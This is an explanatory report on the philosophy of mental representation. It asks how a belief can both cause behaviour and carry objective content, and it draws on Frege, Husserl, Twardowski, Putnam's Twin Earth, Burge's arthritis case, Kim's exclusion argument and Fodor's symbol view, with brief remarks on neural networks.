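# Can a mental representation be both a cause and a bearer of objective content? The problem in minds and in artificial systems

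## What a mental representation is, and the two roles it is given

A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Beliefs, perceptions, memories and mental images are the usual examples. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, and cognitive science now relies on it heavily. To explain how a rat finds its way through a maze, researchers usually suppose that something in the rat's brain stands for the maze. They suppose much the same about the software a self-driving car uses to recognise road signs. There is no agreed definition across the fields that use the term. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) deliberately offers none, partly because the philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists who wrote this joint review might not agree on one. It starts from a loose description, which this report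 also uses: an internal state that has content or stands in for part of the world.

Nora comes into the kitchen, sees a glass on the table, comes to believe that there is water in it, and reaches for it. Light from the glass helped to cause her belief, and the belief, together with her thirst, helped to cause the movement of her arm. Unlike the light, the belief is also true or false. It is true if the glass holds water and false if it holds gin. Her brother in the doorway can believe the same thing, and they can both be wrong.

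A mental representation is a single state that acts as a cause and also has content that is true or false of the world. The dual-role problem is how it can do both. Philosophers first raised the problem about minds, but it also arises for artificial neural networks, where engineers can inspect every cause and people still disagree about what, if anything, the internal states are about.

### States, events and tokens

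Nora's belief is strictly a state, though "event" is convenient shorthand. An event happens at a time, as when Nora notices the water. A process unfolds over a stretch of time, as when she crosses the kitchen. A state holds for a while without unfolding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) offers a test: a state may extend over time, but it makes no sense to ask how long it took. We can ask how long Nora took to cross the kitchen, but we can ask only how long her belief lasted.

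Steward (2000), in *The Ontology of Mind*, argues that philosophy of mind is seriously mistaken in treating states as particular, event-like things. If she is right, talk of "the belief" as an item that causally affects other items needs restating. The water example still works either way, since Nora's coming to believe is a dated event even if her believing is not.

Events also differ from facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on events gives the example of Caesar's death, which happened once, in one city, on one day in 44 BCE. But the fact that he died holds just as well in Paris now. Likewise, Nora's noticing the water happened in the kitchen at noon, while the fact that the glass held water at noon has no place or date of its own. The word "belief" has a similar ambiguity, which is easy to miss. It can mean Nora's state, which begins at noon and may end when she looks more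 closely, or it can mean what she believes, which her brother can share or deny.

A second distinction, between types and tokens, comes from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Liebesman illustrates it in *Types and Tokens* with a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, which are particular inscriptions in particular places, but only two word types, "remember" and "homework". Likewise, if Nora notices water in the glass on Monday and again on Tuesday, there are two token events of one type. A token falls under many types at once. If Nora and her brother believe the same thing, their beliefs are of the same type when sorted by content, but possibly of different types when sorted by which neurons are firing. Peirce also held that types do not exist, and Liebesman takes him to mean that only tokens have causal properties.

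### Vehicle, content and error

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical or computational state that does the representing. Its *content* is what the vehicle represents, or the condition under which the representation is correct. Nora's vehicle is presumably some pattern of neural firing, and its content is that there is water in the glass. The pattern has a location and electrical properties but, unlike the water, it isn't wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* makes a similar point about the thought that snow is cold, which is not itself cold.

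An experiment on language models shows why the distinction is useful. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), researchers copied a pattern of activation (the numerical values of a network's units while it processes an input) from one model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Compared with a control, the insertion shifted Phi-3's output towards the region associated with the original input, but the text Phi-3 then wrote diverged in content from the source. The researchers concluded that they had transferred a vehicle, and did not claim that the two models shared a meaning. The result leaves open whether the pattern had content in the first place.

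To have content is to have *intentionality*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, which evokes a bow aimed at a target, and has little to do with intentions in the everyday sense. Nora's intention to drink has intentionality, but so do her belief about the glass and any fear of spilling it. In their philosophical dialogue *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici prefer to define intentionality through examples like these. They define content so as to leave open whether contents are concrete things such as the glass, abstract things, or features of minds.

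*Objective content* is content that different thinkers can share and whose truth does not depend on anyone's thinking it. If Nora's brother says that the glass is empty, he denies the same thing she believes, and whether she is right depends on the glass. Objective content can also be false, as the content that the glass holds gin is in this case. Many philosophers also take contents to be abstract objects, which Bourget and Mendelovici describe as things that exist independently of what is happening in space and time. The German logician Gottlob Frege argued that thoughts are not mental events, because different people can share them. The definition of objective content does not require either view.

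Suppose Nora now sticks a label reading "water" on the glass. The ink is about water only because people use it that way, so its content is *derived*. Nora's belief seems to have *original* content, which does not depend on a reader. Bourget and Mendelovici treat it as an open question whether derived cases are really cases of intentionality. Philosophers also disagree about whether original content requires a mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental*, if a computer turned out to have original content, we would naturally describe it as having a mind. But some philosophers look for the basis of intentionality in non-mental causal patterns, and on their view things without minds could have it too.

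If the glass holds gin, Nora's belief that it holds water is a *misrepresentation*, meaning that it represents things as they are not. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. This condition separates representing from merely carrying information. A tree trunk carries information about the tree's past, in the sense that its state depends on what happened to the tree, but we don't ordinarily think of it as representing that past. A representation can also have a cause that it does not represent, as when gin produces a belief about water, and it can represent something that did not help cause it.

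Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. If Nora wore them, she might reach to the left of a drinking glass that stands on her right. We would naturally explain the mistake by saying that her visual system misrepresents where the drinking glass is. But the states of her visual system carry as much information about the scene as they did without the prisms, because they depend on it just as reliably. A measure of correlation therefore gives no reason to say that she represents the scene correctly without the prisms and incorrectly with them.

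Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues separate four things that people treat as one when they speak of representations. An internal state may carry information. The information may be useful for the system's goals. It may be in a format that other parts of the system can readily use. And the system may actually use the state, so that it has a causal effect on what happens next. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them further before that information is easy to read off. A state could meet the first three conditions without being used, and Baker and colleagues say that whether such a state counts as a representation depends on whom you ask and why. Nora's belief meets the fourth condition, since it does have a causal effect.

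### Thinking of what does not exist

Modern discussion of intentionality starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wanted a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874, reissued in 2014), he first separates the act of presentation from what the act presents. For example, hearing a sound is a mental phenomenon, but the sound itself is not. He then proposes that every mental phenomenon, and no physical phenomenon, "includes something as object within itself", a feature he calls "intentional inexistence".

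Brentano used "intentional inexistence" in 1874 to mean existence *in* the mental act. Many readers have taken the phrase to show that he was worried about how we can think of things that don't exist, such as unicorns, but Crane argues persuasively in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that he was not. Brentano then believed that science deals only with appearances, and that appearances depend on the mind, so every act of thinking contained its object, whether the thought was of a unicorn or a table. Thinking of a unicorn becomes a problem only if the objects of thought are supposed to be real things outside the act. Brentano adopted that view later, and the observation that made him famous among analytic philosophers dates from an appendix of 1911.

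If one house is larger than another, or one thing causes another, both must exist. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Similarly, a person who correctly denies that there is a ghost in the attic is thinking about a ghost, and the denial is correct because there isn't one. The philosopher Laird Addis asks his audience to imagine that Mars has just exploded. An event then takes place in each listener, and it is about an explosion that never happened.

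This makes aboutness unlike ordinary physical relations. Nora's hand can touch the glass only if the glass exists, but she can believe that there is water in it when there is none. Her belief would still be about water, and she would still reach for the glass. The missing water cannot cause her to reach, so in that case something else must, presumably something in her.

Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue gives two objections to one character's suggestion that a thought whose object does not exist is about nothing. First, a person who thinks of Santa Claus does not have an empty mind. Second, the thought that Santa Claus is jolly differs from the thought that Pegasus is jolly, and the suggestion cannot explain this difference because it treats both thoughts as being about nothing.

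Brentano concluded that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational", similar to a relation in some respects without being one. Crane fairly objects that, without further explanation, the label does little more than point to what needs explaining. *Intentional Objects, Pretence, and the Quasi-Relational Nature of Mental Phenomena* (2013) discusses the resulting puzzle of how Brentano could still insist that mental activity refers to something as an object.

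Thoughts about objects that do exist also raise a puzzle. Nora can go to work and think about the glass she left at home. Her belief is a state inside her, but being about that glass, miles away, seems essential to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality uses John Perry's phrase "local mental phenomena" for beliefs and raises the question of how they can be both local and relational.

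### The two questions

The dual-role problem is really two questions.

1. How can a passing event have a content that is not itself an event?
2. Does the event cause what it causes because of that content?

Nora came to believe something at noon, and this was a single event inside her head. The content of her belief is not an event. Her brother can believe the same thing, and it can be true when neither of them is thinking of it. The first question is how a mental event comes to have such a content, or whether that is even the right way to describe the situation.

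The second question is about *causal relevance*. A property of a cause is causally relevant to an effect if the cause produces the effect because it has that property. If the glass falls and dents the floor, its weight is causally relevant to the dent, but its having been a wedding present is not. Everyday explanation treats the content of a belief as causally relevant to what the believer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental representation gives the example of someone who wants a beer, believes that there is beer in the refrigerator and that the refrigerator is in the kitchen, and so goes to the kitchen. We assume that beliefs with other contents would have led the person elsewhere. But if content depends partly on things outside the thinker, it is hard to see how it could affect what the state inside does. Philosophers have sharpened this worry into three claims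 that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

Explaining how a representation gets its content need not explain how that content affects what the representation causes. Even if someone explained how a pattern of neural firing comes to be about water, its being about water might make no difference to its effects, just as being a wedding present makes no difference to whether a glass breaks when dropped.

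Two better-known problems are closely related. One is how matter gives rise to consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to taste the water. Nora may still believe there is water in the glass while she talks on the phone and gives it no thought. That belief seems to have no particular feel, yet both questions apply to it. The separation can be disputed. Both speakers in Bourget and Mendelovici's opening exchanges find it attractive to identify original intentionality with phenomenal consciousness, and if they are right, a theory of one would be a theory of the other. Even so, someone who knew why brain activity feels like anything could still ask whether the content of a belief affects what the arm does.

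The other neighbouring problem, familiar from Descartes, is how a non-physical mind could move a physical body. We can set it aside by supposing that Nora's token belief is a token state of her brain. As Liebesman points out, this does not require every type of mental state to be identical to a type of physical state. How the belief moves her arm is then no more mysterious than the rest of physiology. But the brain state that moved her arm had an electrical pattern and was also about water, and identifying it with the belief does not settle whether its being about water contributed to her reaching.

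## Objective content as an abstract object or a type of mental act

Nora's belief began at noon and belongs to her alone, yet her brother can believe the same thing. One explanation is that what they both believe is not part of either of them. Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for this view, most fully in his 1918 essay "The Thought". Frege uses *thought* to mean what someone thinks, not the act of thinking it. Later philosophers usually call this a *proposition*.

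### Frege's argument

Frege contrasts thoughts with *ideas*, his word for sensations, mental images and other private items in a person's consciousness. His argument has five steps.

1. Every idea belongs to exactly one person. Nora's brother can picture a triangle much like the one she pictures, but he cannot have her picture.
2. Two people can think the same thought. If both of them think of Pythagoras' theorem, there is one theorem, and not one for each of them.
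3. So the theorem is not an idea in either mind.
4. The theorem was true before anyone thought of it. A mental event, by contrast, begins and ends, and somebody has to undergo it.
5. So the theorem is not a mental event at all.

A thought is not physical either, since nobody can see or touch one. Frege therefore placed thoughts in a "third realm" that is neither physical nor mental, where they exist timelessly, whether or not anyone thinks them.

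The second step is easier to resist than it looks. Two people can read the same newspaper by reading two copies, so perhaps Nora and her brother each have their own theorem, and the two match. Taieb (2018), in *Building Objective Thoughts*, explains why Frege would not accept this. Frege seems to have assumed that if two people had separate thoughts, those thoughts would also have to differ in content. The assumption is doubtful. If two people each think of Napoleon as the victor at Jena, there are two acts of thinking, but they don't seem to differ in content. The contents would differ if one person thought of him instead as the loser at Waterloo.

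Taieb distinguishes two senses of "objective". A thought may be objective because different people can have thoughts with the same content, or because it exists independently of any mind. Frege held that the first requires the second. If he was wrong, steps 1 to 3 do not establish that anything exists outside the mind, and that conclusion depends on step 4.

Frege argued against *psychologism*, which usually means the view that the laws of logic are laws of human thinking. On that view, someone who regularly reasoned badly would be a counterexample to logic, whereas we would ordinarily say that the person was making mistakes. The term can also mean the view that the contents of concepts and propositions differ from one thinker to the next. Frege thought that if that were true, communication would be impossible, since no two people would attach the same meaning to a word, and that truth would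 be only what each person takes to be true.

But psychologism has advantages, as Smith (1994) points out in *Husserl's Theory of Meaning and Reference*. If thoughts are inside the mind, it is easy to see how people come to have them and why logic applies to actual reasoning. Frege had to explain both in some other way.

### The problem of grasping

Frege calls the relation between a thinker and a thought "grasping". He says that something in the thinker's consciousness must be aimed at the thought, although the thought itself is not in consciousness. In notes published after his death, he admits that grasping a thought, such as the law of gravitation, is a mental process, places it "on the very confines of the mental", and calls it perhaps the most mysterious process of all. He then sets aside the question of how we grasp thoughts, because for logic it is enough that we can. His main project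 has a similar gap. He wanted to explain the foundations of arithmetic so that we could understand how we know arithmetic, but, as Burge observes in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, he says very little about how we know the foundations.

The most damaging objection concerns how a thinker picks out a particular thought. For Frege, a person can think of an object only through a *sense*, a way in which the object is given. The moon, for example, might be given as the brightest thing in the night sky. A thought is the sense of a whole sentence. But if grasping a sense means being directed at it, the mind has to pick out the sense too, and if that takes a further sense, there is an infinite regress. Willard (1994), in *The Integrity of the Mental Act*, credits the regress to David Bell and adds that stopping it is just as awkward, because if the mind can reach a timeless sense directly, it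 is unclear why it needs a sense to reach the moon. Willard argues that moving senses into the mind would not obviously help, because someone would still have to explain why being in the mind makes a thing graspable.

The other difficulty is causal. When Nora grasps the thought that there is water in the glass, she reaches for it. A timeless object does not change, and it is hard to see how it could change anything else. Frege still allowed thoughts some effects. He writes that they are "not wholly unactual", and that they act only through something the thinker does. Gregory Currie takes him to mean that the thought acts on the mind. On Willard's more cautious reading, the thought is a condition of the act of thinking, and the act does the causing. For example, aeroplanes exist because people had certain thoughts, which they could not have had if those thoughts did not exist. This reading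 still leaves a puzzle, because Nora's act is supposed to depend on the thought, yet her only relation to the thought is that her act is aimed at it.

A character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue defends abstract contents by appealing to one traditional view of properties. On this view, properties are abstract, and concrete things are the way they are because they *instantiate* these properties, as a tomato instantiates redness. Abstract things would then make a difference to the concrete world all the time, and representing might be a second relation that lets them do so. Another character replies that instantiation may be the only such relation, and that adding a second one looks ad hoc. The reply is fair, but a defender of abstract contents could drop the second relation and say that acts of thinking instantiate their contents.

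### Husserl's species

Edmund Husserl, the founder of the philosophical movement called phenomenology, took this approach in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). He agreed with Frege that contents are objective and that logic is not a branch of psychology. But he compared a meaning to the colour that several slips of red paper have in common. Each slip has its own redness, which will fade with the paper, but all of these are instances of the colour red, which did not begin with any of the slips and will not fade. Similarly, Nora's act of judging has a feature that makes it a judgment that there is water in the glass, and this feature is hers and lasts only as long as the act does. The content is the *species*, or kind, to which that feature belongs, and a feature of her brother's act can belong to it too.

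A passing event can then have a timeless content in the same way that a slip of paper can have a timeless colour. Nora thinks about the glass and does not have to find the content or aim at it, so the regress never starts. We think in senses, as Willard puts it, much as we walk in steps, without having to get hold of a step first. Nora can also think about the content, for instance by asking what follows from it, but that is a further act.

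Husserl could also explain why logic applies to actual reasoning. Smith gives the example of an apple, which obeys the laws of geometry because it has a shape. Those laws hold of the shape whatever happens to apples. In the same way, acts of thinking are subject to the laws of logic because of the species they instantiate, so these laws can apply to real reasoning without being generalisations about how people reason.

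Only some features of an act belong to its content. Husserl separates an act's *quality*, such as judging or wondering, from its *matter*, which fixes what the act is about and how it presents it. If Nora judges that there is water in the glass and her brother only wonders whether there is, their acts differ in quality but are alike in matter. A proposition is a species of matter.

Thoughts about particular things are harder to explain this way, because a species is general, while someone who looks up and says "That blackbird is flying high" means one bird. As Smith explains it, Husserl's solution is that the act behind the words has only part of a meaning, which the speaker's perception of the bird completes. Nora's belief about the glass in front of her would also need her perception of the glass to complete it.

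Willard thinks Husserl has removed the difficulty of explaining how content can make a difference to what Nora does. Acts are events, the powers of an event depend on its properties, and the content is one of those properties. Smith describes Husserl's meanings as "entirely inert" and attributes all the effects to the act. These descriptions are compatible. A machine that sorts paper by colour reacts to the redness of a particular slip, although redness in general has no effects. Likewise, the feature of Nora's act could help to move her arm even if the species has no effects. But the slip may also have been bought in Vienna, and the machine does not react to that. Making content a property of the act therefore shows only that it *could* be causally relevant.

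### Twardowski's products

Kazimierz Twardowski, a Polish philosopher of Brentano's school, tried to keep contents objective without positing a timeless realm. His paper *Functions and Products* (1912) starts from pairs such as drawing and a drawing, or jumping and a jump. He calls the activity in each pair a *function* and the result its *product*. A drawing stays on the paper after the artist has stopped, but a jump ends when the jumping does. Twardowski thought that judgments are like jumps, so a person's judgment exists only while that person is judging. We can still talk about the product without talking about the activity. For example, someone who complains of an incomprehensible question does not mean that the act of asking it was incomprehensible.

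Twardowski would reject the second step of Frege's argument as Frege meant it. Nora and her brother each produce a judgment, and we call the two "the same" because we ignore the differences and attend to the parts that correspond. Likewise, someone who says "the same thing happened to me" does not mean that one event happened twice. Taieb takes Twardowski to allow that two products can be exactly alike in content, although one is Nora's and the other her brother's. Another interpreter, Tomasz Placek, thinks they can only be similar. If contents were never more than similar, Frege could object again that no two people would ever quite agree or disagree about anything.

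Twardowski holds that the possibility of making certain true judgments is eternal, but that no judgment is. Before there were people, nobody had judged that Pythagoras' theorem holds, but anyone who had would have been right. This seems to preserve most of what step 4 was meant to protect. Twardowski also thought that writing can, in a sense, prolong a judgment. The judgment stops existing when its author stops making it, but the page remains as part of what could cause a reader to make it again.

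Husserl objected to accounts of this sort because he held that two things are alike only if they fall under one species, so likeness cannot replace the species. Twardowski could not appeal to a mind-independent species, because he regarded species as products of thinking. He could reply that exact likeness is basic and needs no explanation. Some metaphysicians say this about properties in general, and it is not clear that Husserl's objection refutes them. Husserl later changed his view and began to call propositions products of the mind. Unlike Twardowski, though, he held that Nora and her brother produce numerically the same proposition, which can be in two places at once.

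### Propositions as types of act

The idea that judging is an act of putting things together, or synthesis, goes back at least to Kant. Rump (2021), in *The Fate of the Act of Synthesis*, argues that Frege's opposition to psychologism closed off this approach, but that a trace of the act remains in his later work as grasping. The contemporary philosophers Peter Hanks and Scott Soames have made the act central again, each arguing that a proposition is a type of act.

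When Nora judges that the glass holds water, she picks out the glass, thinks of the property of holding water, and *predicates* it of the glass, which means she represents the glass as having that property. Her act is a token that occurs at noon, and it is accurate if the glass holds water. The proposition is the type of act that anyone performs in predicating that property of that glass. The type is true if performing it means representing the glass as it is. Frege thought that acts of judging are true or false because they involve thoughts that are already true or false. Hanks and Soames instead start from what thinkers do and use it to explain why propositions are true or false.

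Hanks and Soames disagree about what predicating involves. For Hanks, a person who predicates a property of something is already committed to the thing having that property. This raises a problem for sentences such as "If the glass holds gin, it will smell", since a speaker can say this without judging that the glass holds gin. Hanks answers that the word "if" creates a context that cancels the commitment. For Soames, predication is neutral. Someone can predicate a property of the glass while only considering whether the glass has it, and to judge that it does, they must also endorse that predication.

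Hanks and Soames also differ from Husserl in treating contents as kinds of mental activity. Smith stresses that Husserl's contents are kinds of a part of the act, and that this part is not itself an event. One reason to side with Husserl is that it sounds odd to call a type of act true. Running, for example, is neither true nor false, and Twardowski's example of the incomprehensible question suggests that we distinguish what someone thinks from the thinking of it. Soames replies that we often describe types of act by what people do in performing them. A kind of remark is insulting if anyone who makes it insults somebody, and similarly a kind of predication can be true if anyone who performs it represents things as they are. This makes it intelligible to call a type of act true, though it still sounds somewhat odd.

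### Truths that no one has thought

Suppose that a particular fern had an even number of fronds on some afternoon in the Jurassic, and that nobody has ever thought about it. If a proposition is a type of mental act, and nobody has performed an act of that type, is there a proposition that can be true?

One answer is that types can exist without tokens. A choreographer can write down a dance that nobody ever performs, and it seems natural to say that there is such a dance. Husserl's early view was of this sort, since he held that it makes no difference to a proposition whether anyone thinks it, just as numbers do not come into being when people count. This answer brings back much of Frege's third realm, but not the problem of grasping, because thinkers would still instantiate these contents and would not need a separate way of accessing them.

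The alternative is that a type exists only if someone has performed an act of that type. On this view, there was no proposition about the fern, although the fern did have an even number of fronds and anyone who had judged so would have judged truly. This is close to what Twardowski says about eternal truths. It handles cases like the fern well enough, but it has more trouble with facts too complicated for any possible thinker to judge. A defender has to imagine ideal thinkers without our limits or give up the claim that every fact corresponds to a possible judgment. Unthought truths are therefore a problem for both versions, but they hardly refute either.

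### What puts an act under its type

Treating contents as types of mental act explains how two people can share a content only if we know what makes two acts belong to the same type. David Pitt identifies contents with types of conscious experience. On his view, to think that something is so is to have an experience with a distinctive character, and any number of people can have experiences of the same type. In *Is Psychologism Unavoidable in a Phenomenologically Adequate Account of Mental Content?*, Sacchi (2022) agrees that people could in principle share such contents but doubts that they often do. A botanist and a layperson may both think about a pohutukawa, a tree from New Zealand, but by Pitt's standards their experiences probably differ, so they are not thinking quite the same thing. Pitt could reply that only part of the experience counts toward the content, but Sacchi objects that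 Pitt has no clear principle for saying which part.

Husserl says that an act is about white things because it has a content that directs it at them. A related worry is that this explains no more than saying that morphine puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Smith replies on Husserl's behalf that morphine has chemical parts which explain what it does, and that acts likewise have contents among their parts. But a chemist can describe the morphine molecule without mentioning sleep, whereas Husserl picks out the content of an act by what it directs the act at, so the comparison does not remove the worry. Hanks and Soames must similarly explain what makes Nora's act a predication of holding *water* and not of holding some clear liquid or other.

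The causal question depends on whether content is an abstract object or a type of mental act. Defenders of act types can say that a type causes nothing itself, but that Nora's act at noon moved her arm. They still need to show that it did so because of whatever makes it an act of that type. Sacchi imagines creatures who use their concepts exactly as we do but have different experiences when they think. If such creatures are possible, then on Pitt's view they could think different things from us while behaving the same way. We could not then tell from behaviour alone which type an act belongs to, though the character of our experience might still have effects, since different causes can have the same effect. The difficulty is greater if, as some thought experiments suggest, what makes Nora's belief a belief about water lies partly outside her head, where it could not directly move her arm.

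## Why content seems to do no causal work

Gerard O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015), turns this worry about Nora's arm into three claims that philosophers widely accept.

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content.
2. The brain's intrinsic properties do not determine the content of mental states.
3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, so an exact copy would have it too. Nora's height is intrinsic, but her distance from Paris is *relational*, because it depends on where Paris is as well as on where she is.

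O'Brien takes the claim about the brain to mean that *only* the brain's intrinsic properties affect behaviour. If that is right and mental states are brain states, any two of the three claims rule out the third.

- If content affects behaviour, and only the brain's intrinsic properties do so, then content must be one of those properties. But then the brain does determine it.
- If content affects behaviour and the brain does not determine it, then something other than the brain's intrinsic properties affects behaviour.
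- If the brain does not determine content, and only the brain's intrinsic properties affect behaviour, then content does not affect behaviour.

Common sense holds that content affects behaviour. For example, someone goes to the kitchen because they believe there is beer there. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought this claim was not negotiable. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he could not see why beliefs and desires would be worth having if they were not causally relevant to behaviour. He thought we could reject at the outset any theory of meaning that makes meaning causally irrelevant.

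### Twin Earth and arthritis

The best-known support for the claim that the brain does not determine content is a thought experiment in Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

1. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, and some of its people speak English. The liquid in its lakes, which they call "water", is not H2O but a substance with a long chemical formula, XYZ for short. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst just as well.
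2. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and we may suppose that they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and inner monologue.
3. Oscar1's word "water" applies to H2O, and Oscar2's applies to XYZ.
4. So what is inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's word applies to.

The obvious objection is to step 3. In 1750 the word may have applied to both liquids on both planets, and chemists may have narrowed its meaning later. Putnam replies that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass. It can take a great deal of investigation to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. So if Oscar1 had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been mistaken, though nobody could have shown it for another fifty years or so.

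Human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar2 cannot be an exact copy of Oscar1, but the argument does not depend on the water example. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, as it does for everyone else in his community. If a duplicate of him lived where people had swapped the two words, the duplicate would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head".

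Frege could have agreed with that slogan, since he placed senses in a third realm. As a University of Washington course handout on Putnam points out, Putnam is attacking the view that something in the head *determines* meaning, which a follower of Frege might well believe.

Putnam's conclusion is about words, and he describes the two Oscars as being in the same psychological state. In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts, using an example that does not involve another planet.

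1. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and has many true beliefs about it. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
2. Now imagine that the same man has lived through the same physical events from birth until he speaks to the doctor, with the same sensations and the same words going through his head. The only difference is in his community, where doctors and dictionaries apply the word "arthritis" to various other ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
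3. In that community, "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word for it. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, and what he believes may be true.

The man's body and experience are the same in both situations, but the contents of his beliefs differ. When the doctor corrects him, he takes himself to have been wrong about his thigh. This counts against the objection that he never had a false belief about arthritis and only used the wrong word for a concept of his own, which covered thighs as well as joints. If the doctor had merely corrected his vocabulary, he could have said that he had been right about his thigh all along.

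Philosophers call the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings *externalism*. Frances Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, describes it as the received view in semantics. O'Brien thinks the most popular theories of content provide an even more important reason to accept externalism than these examples do. Those theories explain what a state is about by its causal relations to things in the world, which implies that content is not intrinsic to the brain.

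### What moves Nora's arm

Nora's arm moves because signals from her brain make her muscles contract. A duplicate of Nora on Twin Earth would move her arm in exactly the same way, even though her belief would be about XYZ.

Dretske's example of a soprano shows how something can have both a meaning and an effect without having the effect because of the meaning. She sings a plea on a very high note, and the pitch and loudness of the sound shatter a glass. The glass would also have shattered if she had sung nonsense syllables at the same pitch and loudness. A listener might weep because of what the words mean, and Dretske agreed that meaning is sometimes relevant. But the plea reaches the listener's ear as vibrations in the air and travels to the brain as nerve signals, so we can ask again whether its meaning contributes to the effect or only its physical properties do.

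The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) uses another of Dretske's comparisons, which is closer to the case of belief. A coin is a quarter only if a United States mint produced it. A vending machine responds to the coin's size, weight and metal, so it would respond the same way to a good enough counterfeit. The coin's origin is a real fact about it, but it doesn't affect whether a drink comes out. If externalism is true, the content of Nora's belief looks rather like the coin's origin.

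However, physiology shows only that the state of Nora's brain is *enough* to move her arm. O'Brien's claims conflict only if, in addition, nothing else about her belief is causally relevant. Devitt (2022), in *A Priori Convictions about Psychology*, calls the idea that only something inside the brain can explain behaviour "the narrow conviction" and describes it as widespread. One source of it, according to *It Is What You Think*, is the thought that nothing can act at a distance. That principle rules out the water moving Nora's arm directly from across the kitchen, but it does not so obviously rule out a state inside her having an effect partly because of how it is related to water.

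An MIT dissertation, *Causal Efficacy and Externalist Mental Content* (2002), defends a principle that would close this gap. If a thing has one property in virtue of a second, and the second is enough to produce an effect, the first does not help produce it. Nora's belief is about water partly in virtue of the state of her brain, and that state is enough to move her arm. But the principle looks too strong. *Content and causation* describes a stone that breaks a window because it is hard and heavy, not because it is grey and millions of years old. The stone is hard in virtue of the bonds between its molecules, and those bonds are also enough to break the window. Unless the principle is more restricted than it appears, it implies that the stone's hardness did not help break the window.

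### Kim's exclusion argument

A second argument, the exclusion argument, challenges the idea that the stone's hardness has effects. It is easy to confuse with O'Brien's. Jaegwon Kim gave its best-known versions, and the usual example is pain.

1. Creatures with very different nervous systems can be in pain, so being in pain is not the same property as being in some particular neural state.
2. Whenever a creature is in pain, it is in some neural state that *realizes* the pain, which means that the creature is in pain by being in that state.
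3. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If Nora winces, the neural state that realizes her pain is enough to make her wince.
4. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim's heart at once.
5. So being in pain seems to have nothing left to do.

This argument would apply to pain even if pain were entirely inside the head, because it doesn't depend on a creature's surroundings. It also threatens far more than minds, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* considers whether it extends to sociology, economics, geology and biology, which all deal with properties that different physical arrangements can realize. Some philosophers take this broad reach as a sign that the argument must be mistaken, since erosion plainly shapes valleys. Kim's defenders reply that even if higher-level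 properties clearly have effects, we still need to explain how.

Loewer (1998), in *Mental causation*, lists the two problems separately. One arises because different materials can realize the same mental property, and the other because mental properties can depend on relations to things outside the skin. The vending machine example shows the difference. Coins of many metals can be round, so roundness is a higher-level property, and Kim's argument raises the question of what it could add to the arrangement of the atoms. By ordinary standards, though, a coin's roundness helps it roll down the chute, while its having come from a mint does not.

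A good reply to Kim may therefore not help with O'Brien's triad. For example, some philosophers argue that the causal powers of a mental property are included among those of the neural property that realizes it. The two properties then don't compete as causes, just as Gus and his foot don't compete to cause Lilian's discomfort when he steps on her toe. This may well work for pain. But Nora's brain state cannot by itself realize the property of being about water, so it is unclear how the state's causal powers could include those of that property.

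### Symbols that act through their form

Computers help explain how a mechanism could act in accordance with meaning without detecting it. Suppose a machine writes "B" whenever it finds the strings "if A then B" and "A". It needs to respond only to the shapes of the strings, yet if the strings it starts with are true, the string it writes will be too. Given "if the glass holds water, then it is safe to drink" and "the glass holds water", it writes "it is safe to drink", which is what a sensible person would conclude.

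Jerry Fodor, the most prominent defender of this picture, held that thinking works in the same way. On his account, beliefs and desires involve symbols in the brain. As Bogdan (1989) describes it in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, these attitudes have causal powers because of their *syntax*, or form, which reflects their meaning. If Nora thinks that P and that P entails Q, these thoughts cause her to think that Q, so the causal sequence follows the logical one.

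The picture explains how a physical process can be reasonable, but it is less clear that it makes content causally relevant. The machine would write the same string if "water" were a word for XYZ or for petrol. This is to be expected, because a valid pattern of inference is valid whatever its sentences are about. So the form of Nora's symbols can correspond to the logical relations between her thoughts even if it has no tendency to track what those thoughts are about. If only the form has effects, the content of her belief is merely correlated with what moves her arm.

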